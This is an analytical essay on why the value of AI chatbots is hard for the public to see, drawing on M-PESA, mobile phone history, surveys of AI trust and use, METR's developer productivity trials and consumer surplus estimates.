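In March 2007 the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-PESA, a service that lets people hold money in an account on their phone and send it by text message. Local shops act as agents, taking in cash and paying it out. Safaricom advertised it with the words "send money home", which many Kenyans who worked in cities were already trying to do, usually by handing cash to a bus or shared-taxi company and hoping it arrived.

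Mas and Radcliffe's *Mobile Payments Go Viral* describes a survey from late 2008, when M-PESA was less than two years old. Of M-PESA's users, 98% said it was quicker than the alternatives and 84% said losing it would have a large negative effect on them. The second figure is far above the 32% of online Americans who said in 1995 that they would miss going online a lot, though the two questions were worded differently and M-PESA's first users were richer and better educated than other Kenyans.

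Yet 52% of M-PESA customers used it only about once a month. Someone who sends part of their salary to their parents every payday may value that one transaction more than a hundred web searches. This is a reason not to infer too much from either frequent or infrequent use of AI.

Adoption depended as much on the alternatives as on the technology. Mobile payments were slow to catch on in the Philippines, partly because pawnshops already transferred money for a 3% commission. Search engines are a similar alternative to chatbots for many everyday questions.

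Suri and Jack (2016), in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, studied whether M-PESA had made Kenyans better off over several years. They compared how households were doing in 2014 according to how many new agents had opened within a kilometer of them between 2008 and 2010. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because the users were richer to begin with. Earlier tests had suggested that agents were not choosing places already about to prosper.

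Households headed by women gained most. Those that went from no nearby agents to six had consumption per person about 18.5% higher than those that gained no agents, and their rate of extreme poverty was 9.2 percentage points lower. The effects were smaller for households headed by men, whose consumption did not grow faster where more agents had opened. Suri and Jack estimated that M-PESA had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of the country's households, out of extreme poverty and led 185,000 women to make business or retail their main occupation.

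The survey lost 35% of its households outside Nairobi over the six years, but the main results held when Suri and Jack adjusted for this loss. *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study* praises the work but warns that it is a single study in one setting. According to MIT News, it is still unclear exactly why M-PESA raised consumption.

Users valued M-PESA for the benefit they could see immediately. The money arrived, and the sender and recipient could call each other to confirm it. The effect on poverty was much harder to see. A woman who gave up farming to open a shop would not necessarily have traced the change to the number of M-PESA agents within walking distance. Researchers needed a six-year survey to find that connection.

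### Why friends recommend phones more than chatbots

M-PESA also became more valuable to each user as more people used it, which is called a network effect. An account is of little use if nobody at the other end can collect the money.

Counting the possible links between users shows how quickly this builds up. Each of n people can connect with n − 1 others, and each link joins two people, so there are n(n − 1)/2 links. In a circle of twenty friends, there is 1 link when two have mobile phones, 10 when five do, 45 when ten do, and 190 when all twenty do. Doubling the number of phones from ten to twenty more than quadruples the number of links.

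The formula exaggerates the value across a whole country, since most pairs of people will never want to speak. It works better for a family or a group of friends, where people might use most of the links.

The first mobile phone customers in Chicago could call every landline, an advantage that a completely new network would have lacked. But they could reach people who were out only if those people also had mobiles, so this benefit was tiny at first and grew with every friend who bought one. Eventually people could arrange to meet by calling when they arrived, and anyone without a mobile inconvenienced everyone else. Mobiles became hard to give up partly because other people had come to expect everyone to have one.

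A chatbot can explain a tax form to someone even if nobody else uses it. This is partly why chatbots caught on quickly, since users didn't have to wait for their friends to join. Safaricom, by contrast, had to attract customers and shops at the same time, because neither had much reason to sign up without the other.

Chatbot users have little reason to recruit anyone, because they lose nothing when a relative doesn't use one, whereas a phone owner can't call a relative who has no phone. People do recommend chatbots, and employers and schools can make non-users feel left behind, but that pressure comes more from competition or a boss than from friendship. More users may also lead companies to improve the product, which is a kind of network effect, but a user who gets a better answer cannot tell that other customers contributed to it.

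This makes chatbots easier to do without, but not less useful. A washing machine has almost no network effect, yet few people who own one would go back to washing by hand.

### When the benefit carries another name

Many people use AI without opening a chatbot. Gallup (2025) surveyed 3,975 American adults in late 2024, and 36% said they had used a product with AI in the past week. When Gallup asked about six kinds of product that use AI, 99% had used at least one. The six were navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps, streaming services, shopping websites and social media (Axios, *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows*, 2025).

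Gallup concluded that nearly two thirds of Americans were using AI without realizing it. Jones (2025), in *Most people don’t know they’re using AI in their everyday apps*, compares this to not knowing all the ingredients in a takeout dinner. However, the figure comes from the gap between the two answers, and some people in that gap may know how a streaming service picks films but not call it AI. Ellyn Maese, a Gallup researcher, told Axios that there was a lot of confusion about where an ordinary computer program ends and AI begins.

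Other surveys suggest more awareness. Brookings cites a Pew poll in which 57% of adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, while 33% had ever used a chatbot. At least 24% of adults must therefore have noticed AI regularly outside chatbots. However, Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* found that many Americans recognized common uses of AI but fewer could identify all six in its survey.

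Most of Gallup's six products are also poor evidence about generative AI, since navigation and shopping websites were popular long before ChatGPT. But they do show how people can benefit from AI without crediting it. A driver who avoids a traffic jam might credit the navigation app, but not the AI in it. When AI in a product works, people tend to call it by the product's name, and they may be more likely to think of it as AI when it gives a ridiculous answer. No poll cited here measures that difference, but if it exists, people's opinion of AI will be worse than their experience of it.

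Lambert argues in Interconnects that earlier industrial revolutions gave ordinary people things they could hold or use at home, such as cheaper clothes, sewing machines, preserved food, indoor plumbing and bicycles. AI's largest benefits may come through science, and he asks how someone whose family doctor prescribes a miracle cure would know to credit OpenAI or Anthropic. During several weeks off for his wedding, Lambert used AI only for searching and creative work, including a seating chart.

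He is probably right about the companies, but people may still give credit to AI in general. In Gallup's survey, as in Annenberg's, medicine was the only area where a majority (61%) expected AI to have a positive effect. A few well-publicized cures might confirm that view, even for people who never need them.

Lambert's historical comparison is also a little unfair to AI. His list covers the products of more than a century, while chatbots have existed for four years. He himself notes that British working-class wages stagnated from 1790 to 1840 while the economy grew rapidly, so many people at the start of the first industrial revolution would have had good reason to doubt that it had helped them. He expects AI to take about fifty years to spread through society, and thinks the public might come to like it sooner if it leads to useful robots.

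The internet's benefits were partly hidden too. Firms with better connections tended to be more productive, and some of that presumably reached customers as lower prices or fuller shelves, including customers who had never been online. They had no more reason to credit the internet than shoppers in Kerala had to credit a fisherman's phone. AI and the older technologies therefore all have hidden benefits. But the internet also had e-mail, and a grandparent who got a message from a student abroad knew how it had arrived. Some people have noticed a benefit from AI just as directly, such as a parent whose child finally understands fractions or a shopkeeper with a working program. People who have only used AI to search and tidy up their writing have had much less to notice.

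## Why the same tool is useful to some and useless to others

A chatbot's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its correct ones, so a user may discover a mistake a week later or never. A dropped mobile phone call, by comparison, is obvious to both people at once. Anyone who needs a chatbot's answer to be right therefore has to check it. Checking takes much longer for some tasks than for others, which helps explain why people who use the same chatbot disagree about whether it is useful.

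Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand. With a chatbot, a person spends a minutes getting an answer and c minutes checking it, so c is the checking cost. The answer is wrong with probability p, and a wrong answer takes R minutes to repair. On average:

time gained = T − (a + c + pR)

Suppose a task takes 30 minutes without a chatbot. Asking the chatbot takes 2 minutes, and one in five of its answers needs a 30-minute repair, so repairs average 6 minutes per task. A user who can check the answer in 3 minutes saves 19 minutes overall. A user who needs 25 minutes to check it loses 3, although the chatbot is equally accurate in both cases. The chatbot saves time only if checking takes less than 22 minutes.

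Halving the error rate would save only 3 more minutes in either case, whereas cutting the check from 25 minutes to 3 would save 22. A more accurate chatbot may therefore do little for people who still feel they have to check everything it tells them.

If the only way to check an answer is to do the whole task by hand, c equals T and the gain is −(a + pR), a loss however long the task is. Many questions about law and health come close to this. A tenant who asks a chatbot whether a lease clause is enforceable may need a lawyer to confirm the answer, and the lawyer could have answered the question in the first place.

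People can also skip the check. If an undetected mistake is as bad as losing L minutes, skipping saves time on average when L is less than R + c/p. This threshold is 45 minutes with the 3-minute check and 155 minutes with the 25-minute one. It makes sense to accept a film recommendation unchecked, but not the dose of a medicine.

The model assumes that a check catches every error and that users know how often errors occur, though they usually don't know this. It also leaves out people who have no other way to get an answer. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer chooses between an uncertain answer and none, and the uncertain answer could help a great deal or do real damage.

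### Using AI without trusting it

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 51% of Americans said they had used AI to research topics they were curious about. Only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, while 49% said some of the time and 27% hardly ever. Subtracting the 21% from the 51% shows that at least 30% of adults, or about six in ten of those who used AI for research, did so without trusting it most of the time.

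Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the contradiction striking. It is less puzzling if people use AI where they can check its answers quickly or where a mistake hardly matters. Over the previous year, use of AI for research had risen by 14 percentage points while trust had barely changed, so people did not need to trust AI more to start using it. USAFacts reports a similar pattern in the Census Bureau's June 2025 survey, in which 14% of people trusted information from AI but 42% said it boosted their productivity. Quinnipiac's question may also have made some people think of fake videos rather than chatbot answers, which would lower the figure for trust.

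People also use AI for questions they cannot easily check. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of 1,082 adult citizens, 60% had used AI to look up an answer and 30% had used it for health advice. Another 42% said they would not consider asking it about their health. Respondents opposed allowing publicly available AI tools to give personalized legal advice by 45% to 27%, and definitive diagnoses or treatment plans by 59% to 18%.

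Non-users give several reasons, including distrust. Gottfried and colleagues asked the 51% of adults who did not use chatbots about five possible reasons, and the table shows how many called each a major reason. It also shows non-users' answers to a Verasight survey, which offered somewhat different options.

| Reason for not using AI | Gottfried and colleagues | Verasight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not interested (Pew), or have found no use for it (Verasight) | 60% | 48% |
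| Concern about privacy | 54% | 26% |
| Distrust of its accuracy (Pew), or of AI generally (Verasight) | 45% | 37% |
| Don't know how to use it | 29% | 17% |
| Concern about its effect on society | not asked | 29% |
| Other people would judge them | 3% | not reported |
| Cost | not asked | 3% |

Price kept many people from buying early mobile phones, but it hardly matters for chatbots. Lack of interest is the main barrier in both surveys. It probably overlaps with not knowing how to use a chatbot, since people who don't know what a chatbot can do have little reason to be interested.

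Two thirds of the non-users in Pew's survey said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next twelve months, including 40% who said they were not at all likely to. Such answers do not predict behaviour very well, since many Americans who once said they would never own a mobile phone later got one.

### The programmers who felt faster

Programmers can check AI's work with unusually little effort by writing tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code and report whether it does what it should. An AI agent can run the tests itself and fix what fails before anyone looks at the result, which spares the programmer much of the checking and repair.

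Tests also help companies train better models. *The AI Capability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an argument by Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led AI work at OpenAI and Tesla. AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so needs a clear signal of success. Code either passes a test or fails it, but people have to judge whether a paragraph is good, and their judgments are expensive and inconsistent. If Karpathy is right, programmers benefit twice, because AI makes fewer mistakes in their work and they can find the remaining ones more easily.

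Even so, 46% of developers in a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, cited by Dubach, did not trust AI output, and 66% were frustrated by answers that were almost right. An almost right answer can be worse than an absurd one because the error takes longer to find, and tests help only with errors that someone thought to test for.

Programmers can also be wrong about whether AI saves them time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards.

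The developers listed jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each job was then randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. The 246 jobs took about two hours each. When they could use AI, most developers chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

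Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they thought it had cut it by 20%. Their tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning researchers 38%.

In terms of the model, T was low because the developers knew their projects so well, while c and R were high because the code had to meet standards that AI often missed. The developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well have saved time.

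The developers were reasonably good at judging time in general. Their forecasts of how long each job would take with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. But they did each job only once, either with AI or without it, so they couldn't compare the two times for the same job. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for speed, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this caused the slowdown.

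### What changed after early 2025

The tools have improved so much since then that the 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The table compares its results with those of the first trial. The ranges are confidence intervals, which indicate how far chance could have moved the estimates.

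| Group | Estimated effect of AI on time taken | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Newly recruited developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later ranges include zero, but the trial probably understates how much AI helped. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants left some tasks out of the trial for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people who would have lost a lot of time without AI.

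The benefit also varied within the trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 6% overall, and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to speed up substantially. METR (2026) itself concluded that newer models materially speed up developers, unlike those of early 2025.

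In January 2026, METR (2026) tried another method, using records of its staff's work with the AI agent Claude Code to estimate how much longer the same tasks would have taken without it. The estimates for seven people ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long. These figures are closer to an upper limit on productivity gains than to a typical gain, because they cover only the tasks that people gave to the agent.

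Saving time on a task also helps little if the task hardly matters. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Someone might use AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day, but without AI they would not have built it at all.

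Only about 2% of the people METR e-mailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have been more realistic than everyone else, or they may have overcorrected and underrated a tool that was helping them. METR leans towards the first explanation.

People can therefore overrate or underrate how much AI helps them, although only the 2025 trial found them misjudging it, and there they overrated it. In polls of ordinary users, the 61% of chatbot users who say it helps their productivity could include some whom it slows down, and those who say it does nothing for them could be saving time without noticing. Few people outside programming have had their work timed with and without a chatbot.

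### The gap between free chatbots and paid agents

People who disagree about AI may also have used very different products. In a post reproduced on Thread Reader, Karpathy described "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". He thought many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT the previous year and let it shape their opinion too much. He said they laughed at videos of its voice mode failing at simple questions, while people who paid for the latest agents saw far more capable AI.

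Willison points out that many people would not guess the voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model, since they might reasonably expect the best AI to be the one they can talk to. When asked, the voice mode gives April 2024 as the date its knowledge ends. In the same period, OpenAI's paid programming agent, Codex, could spend an hour reorganizing a large program by itself.

According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy noticed in December 2025 that he was writing 20% of his code and delegating 80% to an agent, the reverse of the earlier split. He typed hardly any code between then and March, and he doubted that "a normal person" realized this had happened.

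An AI agent can save a programmer hours even if it fails on half of its tasks. According to Dubach, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and which newer models have since overtaken, scored 719 minutes on METR's scale of task length, meaning it succeeded about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person about twelve hours. Suppose a programmer spends 15 minutes giving instructions for such a task and an hour checking the result, and does the whole job by hand whenever the agent fails. The programmer still saves an average of 719 − (15 + 60 + 0.5 × 719), or about 285 minutes. Real work is often messier than METR's tasks, but checking could take more than five hours before the programmer lost time.

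Now suppose someone looks up a fact that would take 3 minutes to find with a search engine. Getting the chatbot's answer takes a minute, checking it takes another, and one answer in ten is wrong and takes 3 minutes to correct. On average, the chatbot saves 0.7 minutes per search. It would take about 400 of these searches to save as much time as the agent saves on one job, so the searcher and the programmer could give very different accounts of how useful AI is and both be accurate.

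Far more people are in the searcher's position. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, while its agents, ChatGPT Work and Codex, had more than 35 million, about 3% as many (Sina, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026). DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reported in December that more than 100 million ChatGPT users, about one in twelve, were paying. In February, OpenAI had counted just over 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users, so the number of paying users is growing fast.

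Other companies also sell agents, so OpenAI's figures don't cover everyone who uses one. Claude is popular with programmers, but Epoch AI estimated that only 3% to 4.4% of American adults used it in a given week in March and April, and many of them may have used it only as a chatbot. When Pew asked Americans in February what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and less than 0.5% named agents.

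Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) describes a class divide in which AI feels like a revolution to its most intensive users but is closer to "a smarter search bar" for the average person. Axios attributes this partly to access, but also argues that most people don't know what to do with the most advanced AI even where it is free.

Karpathy's second reason for the gap suggests that better access might not change many minds. In a copy of his post annotated by howieserious, he said that even for people who pay $200 a month, much of the improvement is concentrated in highly technical areas. If so, laypeople who are unimpressed by AI may be right about how much it can do for them, while underestimating how much it does for others. A subscription to a programming agent is of little use to someone who doesn't program, and in YouGov's April survey 52% of people said they would not even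 consider using AI to help with coding.

It is hard to tell how much paid tools make people keener on AI, because people who already have a use for it are more likely to pay. Epoch AI found that people whose employers paid for a subscription were far more likely to use AI for work than people on free versions. People who bought their own subscriptions fell in between. This could be because the paid tools are better, or because employers buy them for staff whose work is suited to AI.

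Unfamiliarity does not explain all the hostility either. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) distinguishes people who doubt AI because they have seen only its failures from people who understand it, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it. Demonstrating a better agent might persuade the first group but could easily make the second more worried.

### Whether people should have to learn it

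People who are told they would be impressed by AI if they used it properly can fairly reply that nobody needed months of practice to see the point of a mobile phone. If only people who have learned to use a tool well can see its value, that value isn't obvious, and the public isn't to blame for missing it.

This is a good argument that AI's value is not obvious, but AI could still be valuable. Few people get much out of a piano in the first week. The internet's value was not obvious in 1995 either, since going online took a lot of setup and millions of households with a modem never used it.

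Starting to use a chatbot is far easier than going online was in 1995, but using one well may be harder. A relative could help a new internet user with the setup, and after that, sending an e-mail worked much the same way every time. A chatbot user has to learn which questions it answers reliably, how much background to give it and when to check its answers. Some of those lessons go out of date when the next model arrives. According to Axios, the most advanced users have spent hundreds of hours on trial and error with systems that change every few weeks.

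Most chatbot users are not highly confident in their ability to use chatbots. In Pew's survey, 37% of users were extremely or very confident, 46% were somewhat confident, and 16% were not too or not at all confident. Users can be confident without being skilled, especially if they never check the chatbot's answers.

Practice seems to go with better results, at least among people who keep using AI. According to Axios, Anthropic found in March that experienced users attempted harder tasks and succeeded more often. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over time people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks. Both companies sell the products they studied. People who got little out of AI may also have stopped using it, as with the early internet, which would make experience look more valuable than it is.

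Becker and colleagues found no clear sign that developers got faster over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Learning to use AI may take longer than that, or the tools may have been unsuited to the work. The developers could not easily have told which from their own experience, because they believed AI was already saving them time. A beginner sending e-mail in 1995 could tell much more easily whether they were doing it right, because they got replies.

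## What people would accept to give AI up

Users often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, but they can say how much money they would want to give it up. Economists use such answers to value free products, and chatbots are free for most people.

A product's consumer surplus is what it is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $100 for a pair of shoes but gets them for $70 has a surplus of $30. If the product is free, the surplus is its whole value. To measure the value of free products, researchers often ask about willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give up the product for a stated time. They ask this instead of what people would pay because people who are used to getting something free may give a low figure in protest. Willingness to accept is usually more than the same person would pay, partly because people can't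 pay more than they have.

### Real offers and imaginary ones

In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers offered American Facebook users between $1 and $1,000 to stay off Facebook for a month. Each person saw one amount and said yes or no. The researchers then picked one person in every 200 and carried out their choice. Those who had said yes were paid at the end of the month, after the researchers checked that they had stayed off Facebook. In 2016, half of users would have given up Facebook for a month for $48.49. In 2017 the figure was $37.76, but the margins of error were too wide to show that Facebook's value had fallen.

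This design gives people a reason to answer honestly. Someone who would leave for $30 but refuses $50, hoping for a better deal, may miss out on the $50. *How much is social media worth?* describes auctions that work on the same principle. People bid the payment they would need to give up Facebook, and another bidder's price determined what a winner received, so asking for too much couldn't raise their payment but could lose them the deal. To value smartphone cameras, researchers covered some participants' lenses with signed tape that broke if peeled off, according to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025).

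The research on AI only asked people to imagine being paid to give it up, although the blog assumes the offers were real. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users of generative AI whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. The researchers had asked 1,491 users the same question in July 2025. A real offer would be hard to enforce, because it is much harder to check whether someone has used any chatbot on any device than whether they have been on Facebook.

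### From answers to a total

The answers give a demand curve, which shows what share of users would keep AI at each price. The formula that the researchers fitted is equivalent to:

share who keep AI when offered p dollars = 1 / (1 + (p/m)^β)

Here m is the median, the offer that half of users would refuse, and β determines how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The mean is the area under the curve, because a user who would need $30 to give up AI is counted as refusing every offer below $30. The researchers measured the area only up to $500, their highest offer, so they counted anyone who valued AI at more than that as valuing it at exactly $500.

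| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median, per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Multiplying the mean of $124.50 a month by twelve months and 115 million users gives a total of about $172 billion a year. Even without users aged 65 and over, this is about twelve times the estimated $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide spent on the main AI tools in 2025. Official statistics leave out most of the $172 billion.

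The first survey may have taken place earlier than the table shows. Slides by Collis give the same $98 for a survey at the end of 2024, when 40% of people used AI. For that many users, $98 a month comes to almost exactly the $97 billion that Collis and Brynjolfsson published as the total for 2024, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The rise to $124.50 may therefore have taken fifteen months instead of eight.

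### A high mean and a low median

Half of AI users would have accepted $11.40 to give up every chatbot for a month. If all users had valued AI at that amount, the total would have been about $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion. Most of the value therefore comes from a minority of users. In March 2026, 12% of users refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute $60 to the average monthly value per user, nearly half of the total average.

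By the researchers' count, 44% of working-age Americans did not use generative AI at all. Half of those who did would have given it up for a month for $11.40. Together, these two groups make up 72% of working-age Americans, while about 7% of working-age Americans would have refused $500 to give it up for a month.

In the autumn of 2026, the economist Paul Krugman argued that AI "does nothing" for most Americans. Another economist, Smith (2026), replied in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that Krugman had ignored the benefits to consumers, among others. "Nothing" is an exaggeration, since even the typical user wants some payment to give AI up. But the total benefit could be very large even if most of the public sees nothing special in AI. The internet began similarly, with about a third of online users in 1995 saying they would miss it a lot. For AI, the published mean and median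 imply a β of about 0.41, and on that curve 29% of users would refuse $100 to give it up.

The top of the curve matters most for the total and has the least evidence behind it. With seven offers assigned at random, only about 270 people would have seen the $500 one, and about 33 of them (12%) refused it. Chance could move that 12% by about four points either way, and each point is worth $5 of the mean, or $7 billion of the total. The offers were also hypothetical, so people gave up no money by refusing $500. The fitted curve implies that more than 17% would refuse $500, so it may overstate the mean. The $500 cap, by contrast, lowers the mean. If the 12% valued AI at an average of $1,000 a month, the mean would rise by $60 and the total to about $255 billion. The median depends much less on extreme answers, so it is the better guide to ordinary users.

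How often people used AI was the strongest predictor of how much they valued it. Allowing for other characteristics, the median amount regular users would accept to give it up was about $37 a month higher than for infrequent users. It was $19 higher for Asian users than for white users, $9 higher for men than for women, and $9 higher for people who used AI at work than for those who didn't. People who used AI for technical help such as coding, or to look things up, valued it more, but using it for writing made no clear difference. Older users valued AI more than younger people who used it equally often. These differences don't establish cause, since people who find AI valuable will naturally use it more.

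A third survey suggests that individual valuations have stopped rising, at least for now. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026, but the average valuation per user had fallen slightly since March, so all of the growth came from new users. Existing users may have valued AI as much as ever while less attached newcomers lowered the average, as happened with the internet in the 1990s.

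### Compared with search engines, e-mail and phones

In their 2019 study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked American internet users about whole product categories, such as all search engines. The table compares the 2017 medians with the median for AI.

| Product | Who answered | Given up for | Real payments | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chatbots (2026) | AI users | A month | No | $11.40 |
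| Facebook | Facebook users | A month | Yes, for 1 in 200 | $37.76 |
| Search engines | Internet users | A year | No | $17,530 |
| E-mail | Internet users | A year | No | $8,414 |
| Digital maps | Internet users | A year | No | $3,648 |
| Video | Internet users | A year | No | $1,173 |
| Social media | Internet users | A year | No | $322 |
| Instant messaging | Internet users | A year | No | $155 |

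Multiplied by twelve, the median monthly figure for chatbots is $137, less than a hundredth of the yearly figure for search engines. But the two are hard to compare, because they are nine years apart and come from different kinds of sample, and losing a service for a year is much more serious than losing it for a month. Someone could put off most of their e-mail for a month with an apology, but they might lose their job if they went without it for a year.

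The dollar amounts also depend heavily on the method. In another experiment by the same researchers, people repeatedly picked the best and worst items from lists that mixed losing a product with earning less money. They ranked losing all search engines for a year as worse than earning $500 less but better than earning $1,000 less, far below the earlier figure of $17,530. Losing a smartphone fell in the same range, and losing the entire internet fell between $1,000 and $5,000. Losing the toilets at home ranked as worse than earning $20,000 less. The researchers say this method gives results closer to what people would pay for a product, which is normally less than what they would accept to give it up. Valuations from the two methods had a correlation of 0.91, so the order of the products is much more reliable than the dollar amounts.

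Facebook is the closest match to AI in the table, because both figures are for one month and come from people who already used the product. The typical AI user wanted less than a third of what the typical Facebook user had wanted nine years earlier, and adjusting for inflation would widen the gap. However, only the Facebook users might actually have had to give up the product. The median for Wikipedia was $150 a year (Brynjolfsson, 2025), which is much closer to the figure for AI.

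Nguyen (2025) puts the consumer surplus from a smartphone at $1,245 a month, compared with $506 for a computer and $166 for video and audio streaming. The mean for AI in the 2025 survey was $98, about a thirteenth of the smartphone figure. Some of a smartphone's value comes from the services it carries, including chatbots, so this partly compares a device with one of its uses. Nguyen's July 2026 survey covered everyday products as well as AI, which allows a fairer comparison than figures from different years.

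### Substitutes, habits and paying customers

Willingness to accept measures how much worse off people would be with the next best alternative. Someone who gave up chatbots for a month could still use a search engine, but someone who gave up all search engines in 2017 couldn't use a chatbot instead. If chatbots had come first, people might now see search engines as the minor convenience. A low median therefore shows only that the typical user can get most of what they need some other way, not that a chatbot's answers are worth little. Newport makes roughly this point by calling a chatbot a wordier Google.

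Chatbots are also substitutes for each other. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) studied credit and debit card records for 174 million American consumers in *Competition in Generative AI*. The main AI companies kept only 20% to 45% of their paying customers from one year to the next, and switching increased around major model releases. Consumers differed a lot in how much they wanted AI, but much less in which company they wanted it from. The survey question asked about losing all AI tools at once, so the answers are about AI in general. Most people would presumably give up any single chatbot for less.

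The card records also give reason to doubt that the survey's respondents were typical of the public. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers were paying for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. In the March survey, 25.5% of AI users said they had a paid subscription, which would be about 14% of all working-age adults. Some of the gap is expected because the survey included subscriptions that employers paid for and a wider range of tools. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and matched them to the population only by age, gender and ethnicity. If the site's members use AI more than other people, the valuations are too high.

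Another objection is that willingness to accept counts dependence as a benefit. Someone who has got out of the habit of writing their own letters may want more money for a month without a chatbot than they did a year ago, although their letters are no better. The amount people want also depends on what others use. In the 2019 study's laboratory experiment with European students, the median amount wanted for giving up WhatsApp for a month was €536, compared with €59 for digital maps and nothing for Twitter. The students explained that they used WhatsApp to coordinate with family and friends, so being the only one to leave would have cut them off. An office worker who gave up AI while everyone else kept it might likewise want payment for falling behind, a disadvantage that AI helped to create.

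Some errors could make the valuations too low. People may not think of the AI in search results or customer service when they answer, and they might want more than twelve times as much money to give up AI for a year as for a month. The surveys also leave out effects, good or bad, on anyone other than the user.

### What households did after trying ChatGPT

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied what people did rather than what they said, using records from Comscore, which tracks browsing on the home computers of American households that agree to it. The main analysis compares the browsing of 42,886 households in 2022, almost all of it before ChatGPT's release, with their browsing in 2024. By the end of 2024, 16.3% of these households had used ChatGPT on their home computers. The researchers had a language model classify about 160,000 websites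 as productive (such as search, shopping and education), leisure (such as social media and streaming) or mixed.

Blank and colleagues studied how ChatGPT changed browsing by comparing households of similar age, income and region that had used different sites in 2021. Households that had spent more of their time on sites whose work ChatGPT could later do, such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet, were more likely to try it, and the researchers attributed later differences in browsing to ChatGPT. Comparing users with non-users directly could be misleading, because someone who has just lost a job may use ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time online.

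Blank and colleagues estimated that adopting ChatGPT multiplied time on leisure sites by about 4.5 and raised leisure's share of browsing by 31 percentage points, while time on productive sites did not change. In the half-hour periods when people used ChatGPT, 80% of their browsing was on productive sites, so they mostly weren't using it for fun. They conclude that ChatGPT made productive online tasks at home 76% to 176% more efficient, which left people more time for leisure.

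The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. A one-unit increase in exposure, on a logarithmic scale, went with a rise of 1.9 percentage points in adoption and about 2.9% in leisure browsing. Dividing the second number by the first attributes all of the extra leisure browsing to the few extra adopters, so a small difference between households becomes a very large estimated effect of ChatGPT. If people's browsing in 2021 was connected to their later leisure in any other way, the division would also magnify the effect of that connection about fiftyfold. Households with high and low exposure showed no significant difference in trend before ChatGPT's release, which is reassuring, but the margin of error still runs from about 1.1 to 18 times as much leisure browsing.

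Productive browsing stayed the same while total browsing more than tripled, so the time for the extra leisure must have come from something Comscore did not record, such as sleep, television or browsing on a phone. The efficiency claim depends on a model in which people who spend more time online would normally spend more time on productive tasks too. Because they didn't, the model implies that they were getting those tasks done faster.

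The data don't cover phones, where many people use chatbots, or AI use at work. Blank and colleagues treat more online leisure as a gain in welfare, but gaming sites' share of browsing rose by ten percentage points, and some parents would not consider that a benefit.

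## Why gains to the economy arrive late

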